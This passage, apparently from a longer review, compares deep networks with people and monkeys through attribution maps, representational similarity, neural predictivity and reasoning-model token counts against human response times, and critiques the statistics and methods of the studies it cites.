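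*Explainable AI needs formalization* calls inputs like the skin suppressor variables, and faults most popular attribution methods for giving them importance. That is a fault if the map is meant to show which inputs are related to the diagnosis, but marking the skin is correct if the map is meant to show what the model used. A human importance map would probably leave the skin out, so the overlap score would fall even though neither the model nor the map was wrong.

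### Showing people a model's pixels

Nobody can compute a gradient for a person, but people can take a version of the insertion test. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) kept only the pixels that a model's attribution map ranked highest and measured how well people recognised the object. Participants saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects.

Accuracy alone is a weak test, because people might answer correctly using pixels they don't normally rely on. Muzellec and colleagues therefore also calculated consistency, the correlation across pictures between people's accuracy on the masked and full versions. If a mask keeps the pixels people normally use, the pictures they find harder in full should also be harder when masked.

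Removing the background around the object gave 93% accuracy but a consistency of only 0.38. An older method called Bubbles, which reveals random patches many times to find which ones help people, reached a consistency of 0.56 at one setting, with 83% accuracy. But making the Bubbles maps for just 40 pictures took about 36,000 trials.

Before using models' maps instead, Muzellec and colleagues validated the approach on pairs of networks:

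1. They paired each of 11 networks with the one whose accuracy varied most similarly from picture to picture.
2. For each of 12 attribution methods, they measured how similar the two networks' maps were.
3. They masked pictures with one network's maps, showed them to both networks and correlated the two sets of accuracies.
4. They checked whether the methods that gave the most similar maps also gave the most similar accuracies.

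For ResNet-50 and its partner, the correlation in the last step was 0.70. This is somewhat optimistic, because the reported figures use whichever mask size worked best. A bigger problem is that the validation treats the similarity of two maps as the truth, though the maps may not reflect what the networks used. A method that mostly draws edges would give almost any two networks similar maps, and the resulting pictures might well affect both networks similarly, so the method could pass the validation without being faithful.

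SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of a picture, was the best method on average. Its accuracies correlated at 0.73, against 0.66 for deconvolution, the worst method. Muzellec and colleagues then masked 40 new pictures for 56 participants, using SmoothGrad maps from ConvNeXt, the network whose pattern of accuracy was closest to people's. Participants were right 84% of the time with only 5% of the pixels visible. They did better than with Bubbles masks, but the advantage in consistency wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

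Fel and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's plain gradients agreed with ClickMe maps only 22% as well as people agree with each other. Yet people can evidently recognise objects from pixels that a different ConvNeXt map ranks highly. The smoothing may explain some of this difference.

Muzellec and colleagues also argue that the human trials with masked pictures are unnecessary. ConvNeXt's accuracy on its masked pictures predicted people's accuracy on the full ones about as well as the Bubbles experiment did. But the comparison used only six mask sizes, so it could easily have missed a difference.

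They report that SmoothGrad predicted people significantly better than deconvolution did (p = 0.009). But the t value they give, 1.888 with five degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p value of about 0.06 on a one-sided test and 0.12 on a two-sided one. The evidence from two monkeys is stronger. On one-sided tests, SmoothGrad beat deconvolution at predicting both the monkeys' choices (p = 0.019) and object information decoded from their neurons (p = 0.017).

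*Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar, 2024) had also found, in a pilot with 300 people, that SmoothGrad worked best, but with VGG-16 instead of ConvNeXt. The choice of method therefore has more support than the choice of network.

### Building the explanation into the prediction

A network could instead be designed so that its map is part of the calculation. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) proposes networks called PiNets. A PiNet uses the whole picture to compute a coefficient for every pixel, then multiplies each pixel by its coefficient and adds up the results to get the prediction. Because the network computes the coefficients itself, nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

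Lobet and Chiaromonte call this property alignment, and say a good explanation must also be meaningful (it marks the relevant object), robust (it doesn't depend on the surroundings) and sufficient (the marked parts alone give the same prediction). An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. One PiNet with a very simple final stage classified artificial pictures of shapes accurately, but its maps found the right shapes barely better than chance. Versions with a more suitable design found them about as well as Grad-CAM or better.

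Even an aligned map can leave out something the network used. The toy classifier from the previous section computed a × b + 2c. A PiNet could compute this with coefficients of b, 0 and 2 for the three pixels. If a = 5, b = 1 and c = 3, the pixels contribute 5, 0 and 6, which add up to the correct output of 11. The map assigns 0 to the second pixel, although setting that pixel to 0 would reduce the first pixel's contribution to 0. In the same way, a PiNet could give the mole a large coefficient because it detected surgical ink.

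The robustness requirement tests whether an attribution map shows what the network used. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the network only the part of the input that its map marks and check whether the prediction changes. If the network had relied on ink outside that area, removing the ink should change the prediction.

### Training on human maps

Some researchers use human maps to train networks rather than only to score them. Fel and colleagues call their training method the neural harmonizer. It minimises a loss with three terms:

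loss = λ₁ × map difference + classification error + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

The map difference compares the network's gradient map with the ClickMe map of the same picture. The harmonizer first makes several versions of each map, from detailed to coarse, so that marking a spot near the right one adds less to the difference than marking the wrong side of the picture. It rescales each version to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes a map with values 1, 1, 1, 5 equivalent to one with values 10, 10, 10, 50. It then sets negative values to zero, so that only areas of above-average importance count, and adds up the differences.

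The classification error is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and the last term is a standard penalty on large weights. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other terms count relative to classification. The harmonizer left out the map difference for the many training pictures that had no ClickMe map.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. The vision transformer's alignment with ClickMe rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of human agreement, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Accuracy also rose for VGG16 and ResNet50, but hardly at all for EfficientNetB0. The training recipe included other changes that could have raised accuracy. VGG16 and ResNet50 only matched their published accuracy when trained with the same recipe but without human maps. Fel and colleagues don't report this check for the transformer, so some of its gain may have come from these other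 changes.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, adjusted only the attention weights of a vision transformer, about a third of its parameters. The training data included maps of where people looked in 10,000 pictures, which they had shown by moving a mouse, a cheaper substitute for eye tracking. The loss pulled the network's attention towards these maps and penalised any change in the summary of the picture that the network passes to its classifier. As a control, Knights trained a second copy with each picture paired with another picture's map.

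The tuned network's attention matched the human maps better than the original network's or the control's did. Its attention also shifted towards two known human preferences. The table shows how much more attention per unit of area each observer gave to one kind of object than to another.

| Preference | Original | Control | Tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living over non-living | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
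| Small over large | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

Knights argues that the reversal on object size shows a real change in the network's representations, because the loss had no term for size. But the human maps already favoured small objects, so a network that merely copied those maps would show the same reversal.

The same procedure failed on ResNet-50. The model's correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that this happened because convolutional networks lack a separate attention mechanism to adjust. That can't fully explain the failure, since Fel and colleagues improved both the alignment and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with a different loss.

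Another network matched human maps without being trained on them. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, constrained a network so that its output could never change by more than its input did. They combined this constraint with a loss under which, in theory, the gradient points towards the nearest picture that the network would classify differently. On ClickMe, the network's maps aligned better with human maps than the harmonized ResNet50's did. However, it classified only 67% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75% for the same design without the constraint.

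### Whether the procedure changes or only the map

A gradient map can change a lot while the model's answers stay almost the same. Adding sin(1000x)/1000 to a model's output never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it changes the gradient at x = 0 by 1. So training on human maps could, in principle, teach a network to produce better maps without changing how it classifies pictures.

Limiting a network's sensitivity leaves less room for such ripples, which may be one reason the network from Serrurier and colleagues has clean maps. They also tested whether replacing the pixels a map ranks as important with random noise lowers the network's score. On ImageNet, the correlation between importance and the drop in score was 0.240 for their network's gradient maps and 0.004 for the ordinary version's. So the low alignment of ordinary networks may partly reflect bad maps. But the limit also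 changes what a network learns, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the map alone.

Evidence that training changed a model's procedure has to come from behaviour the training didn't directly target. Fel and colleagues found some for the harmonizer when they tested their networks on the partly hidden animal pictures from their earlier experiment. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, although the loss didn't measure this similarity. A network that had only learned to produce better maps wouldn't be expected to improve on this test, so the training probably did change which pixels the transformer relied on.

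Knights' evidence is weaker. The tuned transformer was as accurate as the original on ordinary, distorted and unusually posed pictures, with strong statistical support for no difference. But the loss penalised changes to the summary passed to the classifier, so stable accuracy is roughly what this training should produce. The result shows that moving the attention did not reduce accuracy, but it gives no sign that the network now classifies pictures in a more human way.

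Error consistency would be a better test, because a network that has become more human-like should misclassify more of the pictures that people misclassify. Robustness is less informative by itself, because the robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested resisted tiny changes to a picture, but their category boundaries still differed from people's. Fel and colleagues also expected harmonized networks to predict brain activity better, but left testing this to later work.

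Even if a network really does change which pixels it uses, it may not change what it does with them. Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that attribution maps helped people spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that the maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there.

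## Comparing internal representations with human similarity judgements and brain activity

Researchers have to look at a network's internal activity to find out what it detects. When a network processes a picture, each of its units (artificial neurons) becomes active to some degree, and the pattern across the units is the network's representation of the picture. Nobody knows which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron in a brain, so researchers compare which things each system treats as similar, or try to predict one system's activity from the other's.

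### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes four steps:

1. Present the same pictures to both systems.
2. For each pair of pictures, measure how similar the two representations are. For people, this can be a similarity rating or the resemblance between two brain scans.
3. Rank the pairs from most to least similar, separately for each system.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

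Suppose a model has only two units. Their activity is (3, 1) for a dog, (1, 2) for a wolf and (3, 2) for a toy dog. One common measure of similarity multiplies each unit's activity for one item by its activity for the other and adds up the results, so the dog and the wolf score 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5.

| Pair | Model's similarity | Model's rank | People's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
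| Dog and wolf | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog and toy dog | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf and toy dog | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The rank correlation, using the formula for attribution maps, is 1 − 6 × 6 / (3 × 8) = −0.5. People group the two living animals together, while the model groups the dog with the toy, perhaps because they look alike. Three pairs are far too few for a real test, since a random ranking would score −0.5 or lower half the time. But the number of pairs grows quickly with more pictures, and 62 pictures give 1,891 pairs.

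RSA doesn't require anyone to match units with neurons. If the model's two units swapped places, every similarity in the table would stay the same. But a single correlation doesn't show which properties the two systems share, and it may not distinguish between rival models. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with brain scans of people looking at 62 objects. All nine matched the scans well once they had been trained and their features reweighted to fit the scans.

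### Odd-one-out judgements

In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one least like the others. In the example, they would pick the toy dog, because the dog and the wolf are the most similar pair. The model would pick the wolf. Researchers work out the model's choice from its internal activity, so it doesn't have to answer a question. The main human dataset, THINGS, contains 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements of 1,854 objects.

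Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used these judgements to compare people with a network in more detail than the single correlation allows. They computed 20 million odd-one-out choices for VGG-16, an older image classifier. Then they searched for a small set of dimensions that could reproduce people's choices, and another that could reproduce the network's. Every object gets a score on every dimension, and objects with high scores on the same dimensions count as similar. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70.

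RSA gave a moderate correlation of 0.55 between the two systems, but their dimensions were quite different. Raters who didn't know which system a dimension came from judged most of the human ones to be about what a thing is, such as food. They judged more of the network's to be about appearance, such as being round or green, or a mixture of the two. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed on closer inspection. The human animal dimension was consistently high for animals, while the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh.

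Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network picked the same object based on different dimensions. This is about as direct evidence of weak equivalence without strong equivalence as behavioural data can give. However, the human dimensions are only a summary fitted to people's choices, and a different set might fit equally well. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, also leaned towards appearance, but less than VGG-16 did.

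### Reshaping a model to match people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to give models the human similarity structure. THINGS covers too few pictures to retrain a large model on, so they used it to build a teacher:

1. They applied a linear transformation to a large vision model's representations so that its odd-one-out choices matched people's, including how divided people were. This teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.
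2. The teacher judged ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, giving a probability for each possible choice.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce those probabilities.

They then tested the models on new human judgements at several levels of detail. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| What the three pictures show | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
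| Things within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two of one category, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The original models handled category boundaries well, as image classifiers learn to do. But when comparing broadly different things, the worst of them was barely better than guessing. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or backgrounds, and the training moved the lizards towards other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading multimodal model at the time, did about as well as the better untuned vision models.

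The scores above human agreement don't mean that the tuned models are more human than people, because the target was the majority's answer.

The models also improved on some tasks the training hadn't targeted. With only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of photographs that tend to fool classifiers, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So the new structure helps the models with more than the odd-one-out test. None of these tests measures whether the models use it the way people do.

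### Predicting neurons from a model

The other approach compares a model with recordings from a brain. Most of this work uses the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Researchers show a monkey some pictures, record how strongly each neuron responds, and run the same pictures through a network. They then look for the weights that best predict the neuron from the network's units:

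predicted response = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + ...

A network layer can have more units than there are pictures, so some set of weights would fit almost any neuron's responses. Researchers therefore penalise large weights or compress the units into fewer variables first, and they score the predictions on pictures they didn't use for fitting. They also correct for noise, because a neuron's response varies each time the same picture is shown. If the correlation between predicted and real responses is 0.56 and the reliability is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7. Squaring it gives 0.49, so the model explains 49% of the neuron's variance after this correction.

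Brain-Score, the public ranking on which CORnet-S scored well, uses this procedure. Anyone can submit a model, and the site tests it on private data from dozens of experiments. For the IT score, it uses whichever layer of the network fits best.

Linsley and colleagues found that alignment fell among the most accurate classifiers when they compared attribution maps, and they report the same pattern for neural activity. On Brain-Score, more accurate classifiers predicted IT neurons better up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half the variance. Above that level, the best neural scores declined as accuracy rose.

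They found a similar reversal in neural recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of a picture, using the same library of networks as in their attribution study. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies pictures better than people do, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019. More training data went with better predictions among the less accurate classifiers, but nothing about design or training explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

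Other evidence suggests that neural scores have levelled off rather than declined. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, notes that vision models have explained about half the variance in IT for ten years, and cites a 2025 study in which neural scores levelled off with more data while the match to human behaviour kept improving. Whether scores are flat or falling, making classifiers more accurate is unlikely to produce a model of the visual system.

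Training a network on human maps may help it predict brain activity. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonizing a network in this way significantly improves its predictions of IT neurons' responses, which Fel and colleagues hadn't tested. This is further evidence that harmonizing changes more than the attribution map.

### Reverse predictivity

A model's Brain-Score isn't lowered when the model represents things the brain doesn't. Suppose a neuron responds to how animal-like an object is, and a model has one unit that does the same and another that responds to watermarks in the corner of the picture. The first unit predicts the neuron perfectly, so the model explains 100% of the neuron's variance. The neuron explains all of the first unit's variance but none of the second's, for an average of 50%. If the model had nine watermark units, it would still explain 100% of the neuron's variance,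 but the neuron would explain an average of only 10% of the units' variance.

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2026) measures prediction in both directions. The forward score is the usual one, and the reverse score measures how well the neurons' responses predict each of the model's units. Muzellec and Kar used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against varied backgrounds. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they added 300 pictures of the same objects in other styles, including outlines and drawings. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an early summary of the work, describes recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques.

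Models that explained about half the variance in the neurons' activity often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. In contrast, each monkey's neurons predicted the other's about equally well.

The comparison between monkeys is an important control because it shows that the small sample of neurons is unlikely to be the only reason for a low reverse score. A few hundred recording sites cover a tiny part of IT and might miss the neurons needed to predict the network's units, but samples of this size were enough to predict another monkey's neurons. Sample size could still be part of the explanation, since a network layer has far more units than there were recording sites, and some of the units that couldn't be predicted may have counterparts among unrecorded neurons.

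Muzellec and Kar compared the 10% of model units best predicted from neural activity with the 10% worst predicted, using each group to predict how well 80 people and the monkeys could tell objects apart in the pictures. The best-predicted units gave better predictions for both species, across different categories of object. The poorly predicted units therefore seem to be where a model's way of recognising objects differs from that of primates.

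A similar division appears between models. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* splits the dimensions of 162 models into those that recur in many models and those specific to a few. The recurring half matched people's odd-one-out choices slightly more often than the specific half, 42% of the time against 37%, where guessing would give 33%. Mineault suggests that brains and networks share a small core of dimensions that account for most of the variation, and that networks have many minor dimensions of their own. RSA would barely detect the minor dimensions, because each contributes so little to the overall similarities.

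Networks trained to be adversarially robust have higher reverse scores. Dodaro (2026), in *Neuroscience Seminars at York University*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that larger networks and networks optimised for a single task had lower reverse scores, while training on several meaningful tasks raised them.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to raise the score deliberately. They trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty that concentrated the variation in its activity into fewer dimensions, and its reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. They combined the forward score F and the reverse score R as follows:

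combined score = 2 × F × R / (F + R)

This rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues call the accompanying loss in the forward score modest, but their figures imply a large drop, from roughly 60% to 33%. A network can also improve its reverse score just by discarding whatever the neurons can't predict. In the earlier example, a model with only the animal unit would score 100%, although it would be useless for recognising anything else.

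### Testing the scores on a known answer

Nobody knows the correct model of the brain, so it is hard to tell whether a model that scores highly is the right one. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with a network they understood. They recorded up to 3,000 units from each of its layers, as if they were neurons, and scored six candidate networks on how well they predicted the units' activity. One candidate had the same design as the recorded network and in most cases differed only in its random starting point. If the method works, that candidate should score clearly higher than the others.

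With linear prediction, the right design usually scored highest, but for several layers of three of the targets, a wrong design did. For example, CORnet-S was sometimes the best match for ResNet18. CORnet-S has feedback connections and ResNet18 doesn't, so a researcher who relied on the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had feedback. Neuroscientists have used this kind of reasoning to argue for feedback in the real visual system.

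Han and colleagues also tested centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method closely related to RSA that compares two systems' similarity structures. The right design scored highest for every target they tested, but some of the wrong ones scored almost as high. How well either score separated the designs also depended on which pictures they used.

Unlike real comparisons, the experiment had no noise and always included the correct design among the candidates. When Han and colleagues scored quite different designs on real recordings from IT, the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.016. The experiment concerned network designs, and networks with different designs might still compute similar things. Still, a score that can fail to distinguish networks with feedback from those without it is weak evidence about the steps a brain goes through.

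A linear fit can also hide mismatches between parts of a network and parts of the brain. Some regions of the human brain respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and some units in networks seem to do the same. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* tests whether those units explain why networks can predict activity in those regions. It fits networks to the regions first without these units and then with only these units, and finds that the units are neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. Predicting a face region well therefore doesn't show that a network contains anything like that region.

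### Using a model to control neurons

One way to separate models with similar scores is to use each of them to design new pictures. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Prince, Wang and colleagues describe making series of pictures that a model predicts will drive a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. They then showed the pictures to monkeys. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting neurons' responses differed in how well their pictures produced the predicted firing rates.

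*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version. The two models predicted the neurons' responses to natural pictures almost equally well. But pictures made with the robust version controlled those responses precisely, while pictures made with the ordinary one did so far less precisely.

This test is more demanding because the pictures depend on everything the model computes between the pixels and the layer that researchers fitted to the neuron. On ordinary photographs, a model can predict a neuron's response from features that merely tend to occur with the one the neuron responds to. Robust models may still decide differently from people, as those that Reznik and colleagues tested did.

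### One brain as the standard for another

How well a model predicts a neuron's activity should be judged against how well another individual's brain predicts it. If one monkey's neurons explained only 60% of the variance in another's, a model that explained 50% would be just 10 points below that benchmark. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes this kind of comparison as the general standard. A model would pass if its internal activity differed from an individual's brain no more than individuals' brains differ from one another, and if its behaviour also matched. Reverse predictivity applies the same idea to the asymmetry between predicting neurons from a model and predicting the model's units from neurons.

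*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also uses other animals to decide how flexible the mapping should be. It proposes finding the kind of mapping that relates the same brain area in different animals and allowing models only that kind. Almost any model will fit if the mapping is too flexible, and even two monkeys' brains won't match if it is too strict. Mappings chosen this way aligned the same area across animals and still kept different areas distinct, which suggests that a method can be strict without making every model fail.

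This standard is harder to meet than a place on a leaderboard and easier to interpret, but it still measures how similar the activity is. Two individuals who solve a problem in different ways might have similar activity in the same brain area, so a model could meet the standard without solving the problem the way either of them does.

### Language models and brain scans

Researchers apply the same linear method to language models and brain scans of people reading or listening. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) summarises earlier work in which larger models predicted brain activity better, up to roughly human-level competence in language. Centaur's brain-scan results belong to this line of work.

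The way researchers split the data into training and test sets can reverse the findings. Brain scans recorded close together tend to resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers shuffle the sentences before splitting them, many test sentences will have neighbours in the training set. A model can then score well partly by detecting which sentences came from the same stretch of text. Keeping neighbouring sentences in the same set avoids most of this problem.

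*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* compares the two ways of splitting the data across the 48 layers of the language model GPT-2 XL. The early and late layers predicted brain activity best when the sentences were shuffled, but the middle layers did when neighbouring sentences were kept together. In one widely used dataset, the correlation between the two patterns across layers was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activity for the words in a sentence. A layer could therefore seem to work like the brain's language areas only because the sentences were shuffled.

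### From a shared representation to a shared procedure

Even a perfect match between representations wouldn't show that two systems follow the same procedure. In the transplant case, rule A adds a patient's life-years to twice their waiting time, while rule B goes by life-years unless the difference is small. Two systems could represent both numbers identically for every patient, with an RSA score of 1 and perfect prediction in both directions, but follow different rules and give the organ to different people. For example, if two patients' life-years and waiting times are (10, 1) and (5, 6), rule A's totals are 12 and 17, so it picks the second patient, while rule B picks the first. The comparison would have to include how the systems use the numbers after representing them.

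A mismatch isn't conclusive either. Two calculators might both add by rule A, with one storing numbers as quantities and the other in binary. 7 and 8 are neighbours as quantities, but their binary forms, 0111 and 1000, differ in every digit, while 7 and 15 (1111) differ in only one. RSA would therefore find the two calculators' representations quite different.

Two systems can also have similar representations because they are describing the same world. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) reports that models trained only on text, when given captions of photographs, could predict activity in the visual cortex of people looking at those photographs. The same models showed a markedly similar pattern of success with macaques, which have no language. This counts against the view, held by some researchers, that such results are a sign that human vision is organised in line with language. A photograph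 of a dog on a beach and its caption both carry information about the dog and the beach, so any two systems that keep track of what is in the scene will share some structure.

Defenders of these methods regard that kind of convergence as a finding in its own right. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to arrive at the same representations. If brains do too, a match shows that the task and the world largely determine the representation. Linsley and colleagues recount an early result that supports this view. A network trained only to classify objects predicted the activity of IT neurons better than one trained directly to predict it, which suggested that recognising objects had shaped that part of the brain. Networks trained without labels later predicted this activity well too,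 so the conclusion is now less clear.

Mineault accepts convergence as the default and therefore argues for studying where capable networks and brains diverge. This is a sensible use of the scores because it doesn't treat a high score as proof of anything about the steps. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists remain divided over whether models that predict brain activity will help explain the brain.

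Some defenders make a more practical claim. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) grants that nobody built AI models to explain the brain, but proposes using them much as biologists use mice. Researchers can alter a model in ways they could never alter a person and see what changes. On this view, a representation similar to people's is a reason to choose a model for such experiments, but only the experiments can show whether the model uses that representation as people do.

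## Comparing how much effort problems take

If a person solves problems step by step, a problem with more steps should usually take longer. Psychologists therefore use response times to choose between procedures that give the same answers. In the transplant case, both rules pick the first patient from the pair (10, 1) and (4, 2). A doctor who follows rule B can decide on life-years alone, because the gains differ by 6. For (8, 1) and (7, 5), the gains differ by only 1, so this doctor also has to compare the waiting times and should take longer. A doctor who follows rule A does the same sums for both pairs and should take about the same time on each.

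Average response times can mislead if people use a mixture of strategies. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* simulates people working out what a speaker means by an ambiguous message. In the simulation, correct answers were faster on average on complex trials than on simple ones, although the strategy that solves complex trials takes longer. This happened because some simulated people gave up almost at once and guessed right, which lowered the average.

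### Counting tokens instead of seconds

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a longer chain takes more computation. The time in seconds also depends on the hardware, so Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT counted tokens instead (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

Developers don't have to tell a model how long its chain of thought should be. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. If its chains grew longer on the problems that take people longer, the training had not directly rewarded that pattern.

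*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, November 2025) compares models and people on seven kinds of problem, up from four in an early version. The table describes six of them, leaving out ARC puzzles. Its figures come from *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that reused these tasks.

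| Task | Problems | People | People's accuracy | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 | 96.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | the same 60 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100% |
| Working out an order from a chain of comparisons | 84 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive judgements about causes in short stories | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

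The main results come from *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). Within a task, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57, so if one syllogism took people longer than another, R1 tended to write more about it. Across tasks, the correlation between average token count and average response time was 0.97.

A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in response times, and the correlation was lower for some tasks. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) cites correlations of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for the chains of comparisons. De Varda and colleagues also found the match in five other open models.

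### Why 0.97 is weak evidence by itself

The cross-task correlation has only seven data points, so one unusual task can produce most of it. Suppose six tasks have token counts and response times, in arbitrary units, of (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Their correlation is 0. Adding a seventh task at (10, 10) raises it to 0.93.

ARC puzzles could have accounted for the correlation across tasks, since MIT News reports that they took the most effort for both people and models. However, Hu and Wang left them out and still found a cross-task correlation of about 0.89 with two other models, so one extreme task can't fully explain the result.

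The larger problem is that the tasks differ in many ways. Sums are shorter, more familiar and quicker to read than ARC puzzles. Any quantity that is low for sums and high for ARC puzzles, such as the length of the problem, will correlate with both tokens and seconds. The within-task figure is more informative because problems of the same kind differ in fewer ways.

Averaging also makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) compared 1,854 people with six reasoning models on choices between two offensive social media posts. When the posts were equally offensive, people took 31% longer and the models' reasoning chains were 51% to 306% longer. The correlation between response time and chain length was 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the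 decisions by type of offensive language. The averaged correlations are weak evidence about whether a model and a person find the same post difficult.

### Whether the model needs the tokens

Three critical letters followed in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue that if token counts measure effort, changing the number of tokens should change the model's accuracy. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the chain. Accuracy barely changed on five.

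Vankov and colleagues also compared 12 sums, some with one-digit numbers and others with two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern whether or not they need the extra computation. They cite Centaur as a warning about relying on correlations, because it repeated 256 digits perfectly in a memory test, whereas most people manage about seven.

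De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning chains are linked to accuracy and vary with known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda's group attributes long chains for trivial sums such as 2 + 2 to a floor effect.

The accuracy test is weak because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve by writing more. When Hu and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, to think step by step, it got 100% on four of these six tasks. Extra tokens seem to help on harder problems. Arthur found that a higher effort setting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of problems that people found hardest, with no such gain on the easiest third. GPT-OSS-120B also solved far more of LeGris and colleagues' ARC puzzles at high effort than at low.

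*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models needed longer chains for harder questions, but that among several attempts at the same question, those with shorter chains did better. Similarly, a person who gets stuck on a sum can take twice as long as usual and still get it wrong.

Vankov and colleagues' explanation of where the lengths come from is harder to rule out. It doesn't fit R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers rather than imitation of worked examples. But R1-Zero had already learned from a great deal of text, which probably included longer solutions to harder problems. Models also tend to write too much about simple problems and too little about complex ones, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

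### Whether the tokens are a performance

In a letter that Hu and Wang summarise, Yueqing Hu argues that a chain may be "performative scaffolding", words that help the model produce its next words without describing the computation behind its answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a chain doesn't have to be faithful for its length to predict human effort. MIT News quotes de Varda as saying that chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so the real computation is probably not in words.

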